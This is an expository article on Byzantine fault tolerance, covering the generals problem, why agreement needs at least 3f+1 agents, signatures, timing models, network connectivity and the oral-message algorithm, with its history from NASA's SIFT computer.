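# Byzantine fault tolerance with authenticated channels: why agreement needs at least 3f+1 agents, and what changes for language-model agents

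## The Byzantine generals problem and its assumptions

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers, or other agents that communicate by messages, to agree on one decision even though some of them behave arbitrarily. A faulty agent may fall silent, send wrong data or send different data to different recipients, and it may coordinate with other faulty agents. The subject grew out of 1970s research on computers for flying aircraft. Its central theorem is that the group needs at least 3f + 1 members if up to f of them may be faulty and each agent knows who sent it a message but cannot prove this to anyone else. Engineers have since applied the theory to flight control, replicated databases and blockchains, and researchers have begun to apply it to groups of language-model agents that settle a question by exchanging text.

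A group of n agents must tolerate up to f faulty ones. An honest agent follows the protocol, the rules that determine what it sends and how it decides, but its judgments may still be wrong. A faulty, or Byzantine, agent may do anything. The honest agents know f but not which agents are faulty, and a protocol can succeed without identifying them.

### Replicated computers and a faulty input

The standard way to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote on their outputs. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) pointed out that this works only if all the working processors produce the same output, which requires them to start from the same input. But each input comes from a single physical component, such as a radar, and a faulty component can send different values to different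 processors. Suppose a faulty altimeter sends 900 metres to one processor, 1,000 to another and 1,100 to a third. Each processor computes correctly, but the three outputs differ and there is no majority.

A single shared wire does not guarantee that all processors read the same value, because a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors register as a 0 and others as a 1. Processors can also get different values from a working unit. For example, if two processors read a clock while it is advancing, one may get the old time and the other the new. Extra sensors do not solve the problem, since the processors still have to use the redundant readings in a way that gives them all the same output. Lamport and colleagues concluded that the processors must exchange messages about what they received, and that two conditions must then hold. All working processors must use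 the same input value, and if the input unit is working, they must use the value it provided.

These conditions do not guarantee that the input is correct. If a broken sensor sends the same wrong value to every agent, even a perfect protocol ensures only that they all use that value.

### From a flight computer to the generals

The problem arose in a practical project. In 1973 NASA asked the research institute SRI to build an experimental computer that could control an aeroplane's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The crew of an airliner at that time could take over when a computer failed, but NASA was studying fuel-saving aircraft with much smaller stability margins, whose safety would depend on continuous computer control. SRI designed the SIFT ("Software Implemented Fault Tolerance") computer for these aircraft, as *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport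 and colleagues, 1978) describes. Several processors ran each critical task, and a processor that needed the result typically took a two-out-of-three vote.

SIFT's permitted failure rate was too small to measure by testing, so its designers had to prove that the system met its reliability target. They therefore allowed for any behaviour of a failing part, even if it seemed "unrealistically malicious", unless they could show that it was sufficiently improbable. The Byzantine fault model began as a precaution against broken hardware rather than attackers.

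The processors had to resynchronise their clocks regularly. Traditionally, each clock read all the others and set itself to the median. Suppose there are three clocks, A, B and C, where C is faulty and A is slightly earlier than B. A might receive a reading of C slightly earlier than its own time, while B receives one slightly later than its own. The order is then C, A, B for A and A, B, C for B. Each good clock is already at the median of its readings, so neither makes a correction, and the two drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues reported that no algorithm for three clocks can prevent this, and that they had an algorithm that withstands M faulty clocks out of N whenever N > 3M.

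In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the general theory in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, which proved the bound for any kind of value. Their goal, which they called *interactive consistency*, was for every working processor to compute the same list of values. The list has one entry per processor, and each working processor's entry must be its true value. They also wrote that the work began with SIFT, whose designers had at first "naively assumed" that some simple majority vote would be enough.

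In his note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport writes that people at SRI had formulated the problem before he arrived, and that he often gets unfair credit for inventing it. He credits Robert Shostak with the four-processor solution and the general impossibility proof, Marshall Pease with extending the solution to any number of faults, and himself with the version that uses signatures. He recalls that before their paper, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault. Knowledge of the problem spread slowly, even among engineers who needed it. A former Boeing engineer told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-plane designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that those who worked on its military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s had not understood it.

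Lamport added the generals later to make the problem better known. Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle, about processes that compete for shared resources, had attracted more attention than Lamport thought it deserved, and he concluded that a problem needs a story. He borrowed the generals from an older puzzle about two commanders whose messengers may never arrive. He first made them Albanian because Albania was so closed that he expected no readers there to take offense, but changed them to Byzantine after his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also live elsewhere. In his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport says the main reason for writing the 1982 paper was to introduce the new name, though the paper also included a simpler description of the general algorithm and an extension to networks in which some pairs of agents have no direct link.

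### The commander and the lieutenants

In the story, divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, although some of them are traitors. All loyal generals should adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Because "bad" is hard to define, Lamport and colleagues focused on the inputs to the decision. Each general i has an opinion v(i), say "attack" or "retreat". If all loyal generals obtain the same list v(1), …, v(n) and apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote, they reach the same plan. Traitors can then change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan counts as bad.

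What remains is to get one general's opinion to all the others. The 1982 paper casts this task as a commander who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and it sets two conditions:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sends.

If the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. If the commander is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, but IC1 still requires the loyal lieutenants to settle on the same order. To solve the original problem, the generals run this procedure n times, with each general acting as commander once and sending the order "use v(i) as my value".

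### Why one round of voting fails

The obvious shortcut is for every agent to send its vote to every other agent and then count the votes it has. Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D, where D is Byzantine. A and B favour attack, C favours retreat, and all have agreed to retreat on a tie. D equivocates, meaning it sends different messages to different agents when the protocol requires the same one. It votes "attack" to A and "retreat" to B and C.

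| Agent that counts | Vote of A | Vote of B | Vote of C | Vote of D as received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | attack | attack | retreat | attack | attack, 3 to 1 |
| B | attack | attack | retreat | retreat | tie, so retreat |
| C | attack | attack | retreat | retreat | tie, so retreat |

A attacks alone. Every honest agent counted correctly, and three of the four agents are honest.

Changing the threshold does not help. Suppose each honest agent attacks if at least k of the four votes are for attack. When all three honest agents want to attack, they must do so whatever D sends, so k can be at most 3. When all three want to retreat, a single "attack" vote from D must not overrule them, so k must be at least 2. If k is 3, the split in the table lets D choose each honest agent's result separately. If k is 2, D can do the same when just one honest agent favours attack. The honest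 agents need at least one more round, in which they tell one another what D told them. Whether that is enough depends on what they can believe about these reports, which in turn depends on the properties of the messages.

### Four assumptions about messages

Lamport and colleagues call a message *oral* if the sender entirely controls its contents, as with ordinary messages between computers. They make three assumptions about the system that carries oral messages, and each places a requirement on the hardware.

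**A1. Every message that an agent sends arrives correctly.** Real communication lines sometimes fail, and in protocols with oral messages, agents cannot distinguish a broken line between two agents from a fault in one of them. Each broken line therefore counts toward the f faults that the protocol can tolerate.

**A2. The receiver of a message knows who sent it.** A faulty agent must not be able to impersonate an honest one. In 1982 this required fixed lines between processors. If messages pass through a switching network, its nodes can fail too, so the designer must count them among the possible traitors.

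**A3. An agent can detect that a message is missing.** Without this, a traitor could block the decision by sending nothing. Agents detect missing messages by time-out, which requires a known maximum time μ for generating and delivering a message, and clocks that differ by at most a known amount τ. If an honest sender should begin a message by time T on its clock, the receiver waits until T + μ + τ on its own clock. If nothing has arrived by then, it treats the message as unsent and usually substitutes a default value.

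Together, A1 to A3 describe a network of authenticated channels. An authenticated channel is a link on which the receiver knows who sent a message but cannot prove it to a third agent. Suppose A reports to B that D said "attack", while D has told B "retreat". B knows who sent each message, but cannot tell whether D told A and B different things or A invented the report.

A further assumption, **A4**, removes this doubt. Under A4, nobody can forge an honest agent's signature or alter its signed messages without detection, and anyone can verify a signature. If A now passes on D's signed "attack" to B, who holds a signed "retreat" from D, B has proof that D equivocated. A4 protects only honest agents' signatures; traitors may share theirs and sign for one another. A4 cannot hold with certainty, because a signature is data that a faulty processor might produce by luck, but designers can make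 the probability as small as they like. When the agents sign every message, A2 becomes unnecessary, because an impersonator would have to forge a signature.

The word "authenticated" is ambiguous in the later literature. "Authenticated Byzantine agreement" usually means agreement with signatures, whereas "authenticated channels" provide only A2. Katz (2021) uses the word in both senses in a short teaching note, *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*. He assumes authenticated channels between every pair of agents and shows that, without further preparation, a sender can reliably reach the whole group only if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. In a later part of the note, headed "Authenticated" Broadcast, the agents also have a public-key infrastructure, meaning that they all hold the same list of public keys for checking signatures. The limit then disappears, and a protocol that Dolev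 and Strong published in 1983 works for any number of faulty agents below n. Two results described as "authenticated" can therefore have different bounds without contradicting each other, because the bound depends on whether an agent can show a third agent who said what.

### Broadcast, consensus and time

Computer scientists now call the commander's task *broadcast*. One designated sender has a value. All honest agents must output the same value (IC1), and if the sender is honest, that value must be the sender's (IC2).

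In *consensus*, also called Byzantine agreement, every agent starts with its own value and the group must settle on one. *What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) defines it by three requirements.

- *Agreement* means that no two honest agents decide differently. It does not bind faulty agents, which can claim any output they like.
- *Validity* ties the decision to the inputs: if all honest agents start with the same value, they must decide that value. Other versions of validity ask for more or less than this, and the choice matters a good deal once the values are free text.
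- *Termination* means that every honest agent eventually decides. It is a form of *liveness*, the demand that the protocol makes progress, and it excludes the protocol that never errs because it never finishes.

Agents can use broadcast to reach consensus when most of them are honest. Each agent broadcasts its input, so all honest agents hold the same list of n values. Each then outputs the majority value, or a fixed default if there is no majority. Agreement holds because the lists are identical. Validity holds because, if all honest agents started with v, more than half of the entries are v. Agents can also use consensus to achieve broadcast. The sender sends its value to every agent, and the agents then run consensus on what they received.

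Consensus requires an honest majority. Suppose that up to half of the agents may be faulty, but all are in fact honest, and half start with 0 and half with 1. The agents that hold 0 cannot distinguish this from a run in which the other half is faulty but acts as honest agents with input 1 would. Validity requires them to decide 0 in that run, so they must also decide 0 in this one. By the same reasoning the others decide 1, and agreement fails. Signatures do not help, because the faulty half signs only its own messages. This probably explains why Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2f + 1 processors as enough when signatures are available, while the paper proves that signed messages work with any number of faults. The paper's result concerns interactive consistency, and a computer that votes on results also needs a working majority.

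All of this depends on what the agents know about message delays, and the literature distinguishes three timing models. In a *synchronous* network, delays have a known limit, so an agent can wait that long and conclude that a missing message was never sent. A3 belongs to this model. In an *asynchronous* network, every message between honest agents arrives eventually, but delays have no limit, so however long an agent waits, it cannot tell whether a missing message was never sent or is still on its way.

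The *partially synchronous* model lies between them. Message delays have a limit that holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that protocols for this model are typically designed never to violate agreement, however late messages arrive, and to guarantee a decision only after stabilisation. In an alternative definition, equivalent for this purpose, the limit always holds but nobody knows its size in advance.

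The clocks in A3 matter as much as the limit on delays. Lamport and colleagues report that if messages can travel arbitrarily fast and the agents cannot build synchronised clocks, no algorithm solves the generals' problem, even when delays have an upper limit. This holds even if traitors can do nothing worse than fail to send messages. An impossibility proved under favourable timing also holds under worse timing, because a protocol that copes with unlimited delays would also cope with short ones (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021). A lower bound on group size is therefore strongest when its proof assumes a synchronous network.

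In a synchronous network where every pair of agents shares an authenticated channel but agents have no signatures, a protocol can guarantee broadcast and consensus despite up to f arbitrarily faulty agents if and only if the number of agents, n, is at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one fault therefore requires at least four agents, two faults require seven, and three require ten. The only exception is broadcast between two agents, which is trivial because there is no second lieutenant to disagree with the first. Pease and colleagues proved that no protocol can provide these guarantees for a group of three or more agents below the bound, even with unlimited rounds of messages.

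## Why 3f agents are too few

The smallest case below the bound is three agents, one of which may be faulty. If no protocol works for three agents, none works for larger groups of up to 3f agents, because three agents could divide the larger group's roles among themselves and run its protocol.

### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues begin with a commander and two lieutenants, where the only possible orders are "attack" and "retreat". Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Condition IC2 requires a loyal lieutenant to obey a loyal commander, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.

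Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal, tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "he said 'retreat'" from Lieutenant 2. He can tell that one of them is a traitor, but not which one, because either could be framing the other (Roughgarden, 2021). Since he must attack if the commander is loyal, he must also attack here.

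Lieutenant 2 is in the same position with the orders reversed. He receives "retreat" from the commander and a report from Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "attack". He would have received the same messages if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he must retreat. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

A lieutenant who hears conflicting accounts cannot safely declare the commander faulty and fall back on a default order. The commander may be loyal and the other lieutenant may be lying, in which case the fallback violates IC2. Dolev (1981) rejects this option in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*.

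Lamport and colleagues advise the reader to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning". They write that the conclusion is correct, but that they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors than in this one.

The argument is incomplete because it covers only one exchange of reports. In a longer protocol, Lieutenant 1 could question the other two for many rounds and look for inconsistencies. A traitorous Lieutenant 2 would have to keep answering like a loyal lieutenant who had been told to retreat. But the loyal lieutenant's answers would depend on the commander's later messages to him, which would depend on his own earlier replies. The two scenarios do not show that a traitor can always find a consistent set of lies.

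### A ring of six agents

Pease and colleagues had already rigorously proved the three-agent case in 1980. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives another proof, using a construction that produces all the lies at once. This proof applies to consensus, here with inputs of 0 or 1.

Assume that some protocol guarantees consensus for three agents, A, B and C, when one of them may be faulty. The protocol consists of three programs, one for each agent, and each program has a link to each of the other two. For the moment, assume that the programs do not use random numbers. Take two copies of each program and connect the six in a ring:

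A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – back to A

A, B and C start with input 0, and A′, B′ and C′ start with input 1. Each agent is linked to one copy of each of the other two programs. C, for example, is linked to B and to A′ instead of A. C cannot detect the difference because it sees only the messages that arrive on its two links.

The proof uses the six-agent ring only to compare what two neighbours see there with what they could see in an ordinary group of three. It does not assume that the protocol, which is designed for three agents, works properly in the ring.

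In the ring, B and C exchange messages with each other, while B's other link leads to A and C's other link leads to A′. In a group of three, a faulty A could create the same situation for B and C by simulating the programs A′, B′, C′ and A, connected in a chain as in the ring. It sends C whatever the simulated A′ would send, sends B whatever the simulated A would send, and feeds B's and C's replies back into the simulation. B and C then receive the same messages as in the ring, so they make the same decisions. In the group of three they are honest and both start with 0, so validity requires them to decide 0. They must therefore decide 0 in the ring too.

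The same reasoning applies to two other pairs of neighbours:

| Honest pair | Their inputs | Faulty agent in the group of three | Programs it simulates | What the pair must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 and 0 | A | A′, B′, C′, A | 0, by validity |
| A′ and B′ | 1 and 1 | C | C′, A, B, C | 1, by validity |
| C and A′ | 0 and 1 | B | B′, C′, A, B | the same value, by agreement |

C must decide 0 because of what it shares with B, and A′ must decide 1 because of what it shares with B′, but C and A′ must also decide the same value. This is a contradiction, so the assumed protocol cannot exist.

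Broadcast also needs more than 3f agents, because a group with an honest majority could use a broadcast protocol to reach consensus. This confirms the informal argument about the commander and his lieutenants.

Agreement among 3f agents remains impossible even if agents may abstain. In a weaker task called *crusader agreement*, an honest agent may output "no value" instead of a decision, provided that no two honest agents output different values. Validity still requires a decision when all honest agents have the same input, so in the ring C must still output 0 and A′ must still output 1, which violates that condition.

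### From three agents to 3f

Suppose a protocol for six agents, numbered 1 to 6, tolerated two faults. Three agents, X, Y and Z, could then run it. X would run the programs of agents 1 and 2, Y those of 3 and 4, and Z those of 5 and 6. Each would give its own input to both of its programs. A message from agent 1 to agent 2 would stay inside X, while a message from agent 1 to agent 3 would travel over the link from X to Y, labelled with the simulated sender and recipient. Y would accept messages labelled as coming from agents 1 or 2 only over its link to X, so Z could not impersonate them. At the end, X would adopt agent 1's decision, Y agent 3's, and Z agent 5's.

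If Z is faulty, only agents 5 and 6 can misbehave. The six-agent protocol tolerates two faults, so agents 1 to 4 all decide the same value, and X and Y agree. If X and Y both start with 0, then agents 1 to 4 all start with 0 and decide 0, so validity holds too. The argument is the same if X or Y is the faulty agent. The three agents would therefore have a consensus protocol that tolerates one fault. The ring proof shows that this is impossible, so no six-agent protocol can tolerate two faults.

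For any f, each of the three agents simulates f agents of the larger group. The argument also covers smaller groups. With five agents and two faults, for example, the three simulators run two, two and one. It fails for seven agents and two faults because one simulator would have to run at least three agents. If that simulator were faulty, at least three of the seven would misbehave, which is more than the protocol tolerates. In general, the reduction works for up to 3f agents and fails at 3f + 1.

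Lamport and colleagues used this reduction for broadcast, with one agent simulating the commander and up to f − 1 lieutenants. They called the simulated generals Albanian and the three who simulate them Byzantine.

In the group of six, agents 1 and 2 may find that agents 3 and 4 contradict agents 5 and 6. Either pair could be faulty, so agents 1 and 2 can't identify the faulty pair by counting accusers. Dolev describes a more extreme case, in which an agent receives a message from z and every other agent says it received something different. This doesn't prove that z is faulty, because z and the receiving agent may be the only honest ones. An agent can conclude something from the number of reports against another agent only if it knows a limit on the number of faults.

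### What the proof requires

The ring proof relies on two features of the setting:

- **A faulty agent can send each neighbour whatever that neighbour would receive in another run.** This requires the faulty agent to know the programs and to have enough computing power to run several of them at once. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n≤3f* (2019) includes this condition in the theorem: no protocol can guarantee agreement with n ≤ 3f if the faulty agents can simulate n + f agents. For three agents and one fault, that means simulating four, as in the table.
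- **Messages carry no proof of origin that a receiver can pass on.** When A deceives B, it may have to report things that C supposedly said in a conversation that never took place. With oral messages, B cannot check these reports. If C signed its messages, A would have to forge C's signature, and the simulation would fail.

The faulty agent does not need to do much else. It does not need to read the messages between the two honest agents, so private links would not stop it, and it can make up the inputs of the agents it simulates. It never impersonates an honest agent on that agent's own link, and it does not block or delay anyone's messages. The six programs can run in perfectly synchronised rounds, so the bound holds even under the best timing conditions. (Slow networks raise a separate problem, which has its own proof.)

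More rounds or a cleverer protocol cannot help, because the proof covers any protocol, with no limit on the number of rounds, the length of the messages or the computing power of the honest agents. If honest agents cross-examine one another, the simulated agents in the ring take part too, and they answer exactly as honest agents would. The faulty agent produces its lies by running the protocol's own programs, so it doesn't have to invent them.

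Any three-agent protocol can fail if one agent is faulty, though its designer can choose how. If the agents always decide 0, they agree, but they violate validity whenever all honest agents start with 1. If they exchange inputs once and take the majority, they satisfy validity, but a faulty agent can make the honest agents disagree by reporting a different input to each.

### Randomised protocols

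The argument so far assumes that the programs are deterministic. If the agents make random choices, the ring also limits the probability that a protocol succeeds.

Suppose the agents in the ring flip coins. In every run, at least one of these conditions fails: B and C both decide 0, A′ and B′ both decide 1, and C and A′ decide the same value. Their probabilities of failure therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one is a third or more. Each is also the probability that the protocol fails in a group of three against the faulty agent in the table, which flips coins for the programs it simulates. So for any randomised protocol, some faulty agent can make it fail at least a third of the time. Repeating the protocol does not avoid this limit, because a series of repetitions followed by a final decision is itself a randomised protocol.

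Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 Error is Impossible for n≤3f* (2021) extends the impossibility result with a constant error probability to crusader agreement, so letting agents abstain does not help here either.

Anna Karlin and Andrew Yao proved that when at least a third of the agents may be faulty, no broadcast protocol can guarantee success with a probability above 2/3. The result is unpublished, but Graham and Yao (1989) report it in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*. With three agents and one fault, a protocol can reach exactly 2/3. These results assume that faulty agents must choose their messages for a round before they see what the honest agents send in that round.

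Graham and Yao gave the faulty agents more power by letting them listen to every link and wait for the honest agents' messages in each round before sending their own. With three agents, one of them faulty, the best possible probability of success then falls to exactly (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

A short protocol achieves this. The commander sends a bit to both lieutenants. With probability p, Lieutenant 1 adopts the bit he received, and otherwise he adopts the opposite bit. He then tells Lieutenant 2 which bit he adopted. If it matches the bit Lieutenant 2 received from the commander, Lieutenant 2 adopts it. If not, Lieutenant 2 adopts the commander's bit with probability p and Lieutenant 1's bit otherwise.

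If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, the loyal lieutenant gets the correct bit with probability at least p. If the commander is a traitor and sends the lieutenants different bits, they disagree only when both keep the bits he sent. This happens with probability p², so they agree with probability 1 − p². A larger p therefore protects better against a traitorous lieutenant but worse against a traitorous commander. The two guarantees are equal when p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618. Graham and Yao proved that no protocol does better in this model, however many rounds it uses. Even when everyone is loyal, Lieutenant 1 in their protocol flips the commander's bit about 38% of the time.

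Results for larger groups are less complete. Graham and Yao analysed a restricted type of protocol in which the commander sends a bit to everyone and each lieutenant in turn then broadcasts one bit. They showed that the probability of success falls below any chosen level ε, between 0 and 1, once the fraction of faulty agents exceeds

1 − log √(1 − ε) / log(1 − √(1 − ε)).

For ε = 1/2 this is about 0.72, so if more than about 72% of the agents may be faulty, no protocol of this type can guarantee even a 50% chance of success. This holds even though a faulty lieutenant in this model must send the same bit to everyone.

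A group below the bound can thus use randomness to succeed some of the time, but its risk of failure is large. With three agents and one fault, that risk is at least one in three. Adding a fourth agent makes it possible to guarantee success.

### Approximate agreement

Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement, where honest agents only have to end up close together, requires just as many agents as exact agreement. Approximate agreement might be enough for many decisions about a number, such as a time or a measurement.

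In their version the commander orders a time of attack. All loyal lieutenants must attack within 10 minutes of one another, and if the commander is loyal, they must attack within 10 minutes of the time he ordered. Suppose there were a protocol that achieved this for three generals with one traitor. The generals could then use it to agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander orders the time 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and each lieutenant follows two steps:

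1. If the time he obtains is 1:10 or earlier, he attacks. If it is 1:50 or later, he retreats. Otherwise he goes on to step 2.
2. He asks the other lieutenant what he decided in step 1. If the other lieutenant reached a decision, he copies it. Otherwise he retreats.

If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant obtains a time within 10 minutes of 1:00 or 2:00, so he decides correctly in step 1 without consulting the other lieutenant, who may be a traitor.

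If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times differ by at most 10 minutes. They cannot make opposite decisions in step 1, because that would require one to have 1:10 or earlier and the other 1:50 or later. If one obtains 1:08 and the other 1:15, for example, the first attacks and the second copies him. If neither decides in step 1, both retreat. The lieutenants therefore reach exact agreement, which is impossible with three generals and one traitor, so the approximate protocol cannot exist. The simulation described above extends this result to any group of three or more with at most 3f members.

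The same argument works for any tolerance, not just 10 minutes, provided that the commander can choose two times separated by more than triple that tolerance. A looser tolerance helps only when it is large compared with the range of possible values.

### Networks with missing links

The examples so far assume that every agent has a direct link to every other. When some links are missing, agents have to relay messages for one another, and a faulty agent can change the messages it relays. In *The Byzantine generals strike again*, Dolev (1982) showed that agreement with f faulty agents is possible in such networks if and only if there are at least 3f + 1 agents and the network stays connected after the removal of any 2f of them (a *connectivity* of at least 2f + 1).

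Even with 3f+1 agents, agreement can be impossible if the network has too few links. Suppose there are four agents, enough to tolerate one fault, and x and y are each linked to u and w, but x is not linked to y, and u is not linked to w. Now x broadcasts a value, and y hears from u that x sent "attack" and from w that x sent "retreat". If x is honest, one of the relays is lying, but y cannot tell which. IC2 requires y to output "attack" if w is lying and "retreat" if u is lying, so y cannot satisfy it in both cases. In his 1981 paper, Dolev describes the faulty relay as a "filter" between x and y. The problem remains even if x and y know that the faulty agent must be u or w.

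The same problem arises in any network where removing 2f or fewer agents can disconnect the rest. We can divide those agents into two groups of at most f each, with one group taking the role of u and the other the role of w. Either group may consist entirely of faulty agents.

With a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, any two honest agents can communicate as reliably as if they had a direct link, even if some relays are faulty. By Menger's theorem, at least 2f + 1 paths connect the two agents, and no two of these paths share a relay. The sender sends a copy of its message along each path. At most f paths contain a faulty agent, so at least f + 1 copies arrive unchanged, and the receiver accepts a value if it receives at least f + 1 copies of it.

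This works even if the agents know who belongs to the group but not how the network is laid out. In Dolev's method, each relay adds to a message the name of the neighbour that passed it on. A faulty relay can invent an earlier route, but the next honest agent records the faulty relay's name. Every false copy therefore carries the name of at least one faulty agent, so f faulty agents can produce at most f false copies whose routes share no relay.

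Four agents that must tolerate one fault therefore need a direct link between every pair. Seven agents that must tolerate two faults need a connectivity of five, so each must have links to at least five of the other six. A ring cannot tolerate even one fault, however many agents it contains, because removing two agents can split it. These connectivity requirements assume that links work in both directions. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2012) points out that when some links are one-way, the minimum of 3f + 1 agents still applies, but a connectivity above 2f is no longer necessary.

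## How 3f+1 agents reach agreement without signatures

When a group has at least 3f + 1 agents and a direct link between every pair, honest agents can overcome up to f faults by telling one another what they have heard. Lamport and colleagues gave a broadcast protocol for this, the Oral Message algorithm OM(m), in which a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants so that conditions IC1 and IC2 hold. Here m is the number of times the lieutenants relay what they have heard. To tolerate f traitors, a group runs OM(f).

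### The oral-message algorithm

If an expected message does not arrive, a lieutenant treats it as "retreat". To combine reports that may conflict, he uses a function called *majority*, which must return v whenever more than half of its inputs are v. If no value has a majority, the function may return anything, as long as every lieutenant uses the same function. It could return "retreat", or the median if the values have a natural order. If processors read a working sensor while its value is changing, using the median ensures that they agree on a value within the range of their readings.

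```
OM(0):
    the commander sends his value to every lieutenant
    each lieutenant uses what he receives (RETREAT if nothing)

OM(m), for m > 0:
    the commander sends his value to every lieutenant
    for each lieutenant i:
        v(i) := what i received (RETREAT if nothing)
        i acts as commander in OM(m-1) to send v(i)
            to the other n-2 lieutenants
    for each lieutenant i:
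        for each other lieutenant j:
            v(j) := what i obtained from j through OM(m-1)
        i uses majority(v(1), ..., v(n-1))
```

In OM(1), each lieutenant tells the others what the commander told him, and the exchange ends there. In OM(2), each lieutenant sends this report as its own OM(1) broadcast, so the others also tell one another what he reported to them. Many of these broadcasts run at once, so each lieutenant puts his own number in front of any value he passes on. The message "5, 3, attack" means that Lieutenant 5 says Lieutenant 3 told him that the commander ordered an attack.

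### Four generals and one traitor

With n = 4 and f = 1, the generals run OM(1), which takes two rounds. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. In round 2, Lieutenant 3 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat" and Lieutenant 2 that it was "attack".

| Honest lieutenant | Holds after round 1 | Holds after round 2: v(1), v(2), v(3) | Obeys |
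|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack, attack, retreat | attack |
| 2 | attack | attack, attack, attack | attack |

The two lists differ in their last entry, but each loyal lieutenant still has two correct entries out of three, his own and the other loyal lieutenant's, so he obeys the commander whatever Lieutenant 3 sends.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1, "retreat" to Lieutenant 2 and "wait" to Lieutenant 3. All three lieutenants are loyal, so they relay these orders truthfully.

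| Honest lieutenant | Holds after round 1 | Holds after round 2: v(1), v(2), v(3) | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack, retreat, wait | retreat (no majority) |
| 2 | retreat | attack, retreat, wait | retreat (no majority) |
| 3 | wait | attack, retreat, wait | retreat (no majority) |

No order has a majority, but all three lieutenants have the same list, so they all default to "retreat". If the commander had sent "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3, all three would have attacked, including Lieutenant 3.

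Lieutenant 1 sees the list "attack, attack, retreat" both when Lieutenant 3 lies and when the commander sends Lieutenant 3 a different order. Attacking is safe in both cases, so the lieutenants don't need to work out which case they are in. With only two lieutenants, the list would be "attack, retreat", and no rule for choosing an order from it is safe.

### Why the algorithm works

Lamport and colleagues prove the loyal-commander and traitorous-commander cases separately. For a loyal commander, they use the lemma that OM(m) satisfies IC2 if there are more than 2k + m generals and at most k are traitors.

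The lemma needs separate numbers for relay rounds (m) and traitors (k). When a loyal commander's lieutenants start relaying his order, m falls by one and he leaves the group, but all k traitors may remain.

The proof is by induction on m. For m = 0, the commander sends his order directly and it arrives correctly. For m > 0, the induction hypothesis is that the lemma holds for m − 1. The loyal commander sends v to all n − 1 lieutenants, and each loyal lieutenant passes v on through OM(m − 1) in a group of n − 1. Since n > 2k + m, we have n − 1 > 2k + (m − 1), so the lemma applies to this smaller group. Every loyal lieutenant therefore obtains v from every other loyal lieutenant. There are more than 2k lieutenants, so most of them are loyal. Most entries in each loyal lieutenant's list are then v, and *majority* returns v.

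By the theorem, OM(f) satisfies both IC1 and IC2 if there are more than 3f generals and at most f of them are traitors. If the commander is loyal, setting both k and m to f in the lemma shows that IC2 holds with more than 2f + f = 3f generals. This step requires the full 3f + 1. IC1 then follows from IC2.

If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. There are at least 3f lieutenants, which is more than 3(f − 1), so by induction OM(f − 1) satisfies both conditions among them. Any two loyal lieutenants therefore obtain the same v(j) for every lieutenant j, loyal or not. Their lists are identical, so they obey the same order. This case needs only 3f − 2 lieutenants.

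The loyal-commander case breaks down with six generals, two of them traitors. When a loyal lieutenant passes on the commander's order to the other four lieutenants, two of whom are traitors, each loyal recipient ends up with four versions, one received directly and three from the other recipients. The traitors can falsify two of the four, which leaves no majority. With seven generals there are five recipients, three of them loyal, and the correct version wins by three to two.

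The lieutenants must also count reports in the right order. Mark Nelson (2008), in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, worked through an example with seven generals, two of them traitorous lieutenants. Each lieutenant also sends reports to himself and has 30 reports after the last round. Only 12 of these have passed through loyal generals alone, so a single vote over all 30 could go wrong. The algorithm instead groups the reports by the lieutenant who first passed on the commander's order, which makes six groups of five. If that lieutenant is loyal, three of the five reports are accurate, and a majority vote within the group gives the right order. Four of the six lieutenants are loyal, so a second vote across the groups also gives the right order.

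Researchers later checked the proof by machine. Bevier and Young's verification, published in 1990, took them about a month, and they thought the published proof left out a good deal of complexity. Rushby (1992), in *Formal Verification of an Oral Messages Algorithm for Interactive Consistency*, disagreed. He restated the algorithm so that every agent sends a value, which makes each recursive step a smaller copy of the whole problem. His verification then took about four days and stayed close to the published proof. However, he called the description of the 1980 version of the algorithm "a challenge to comprehension".

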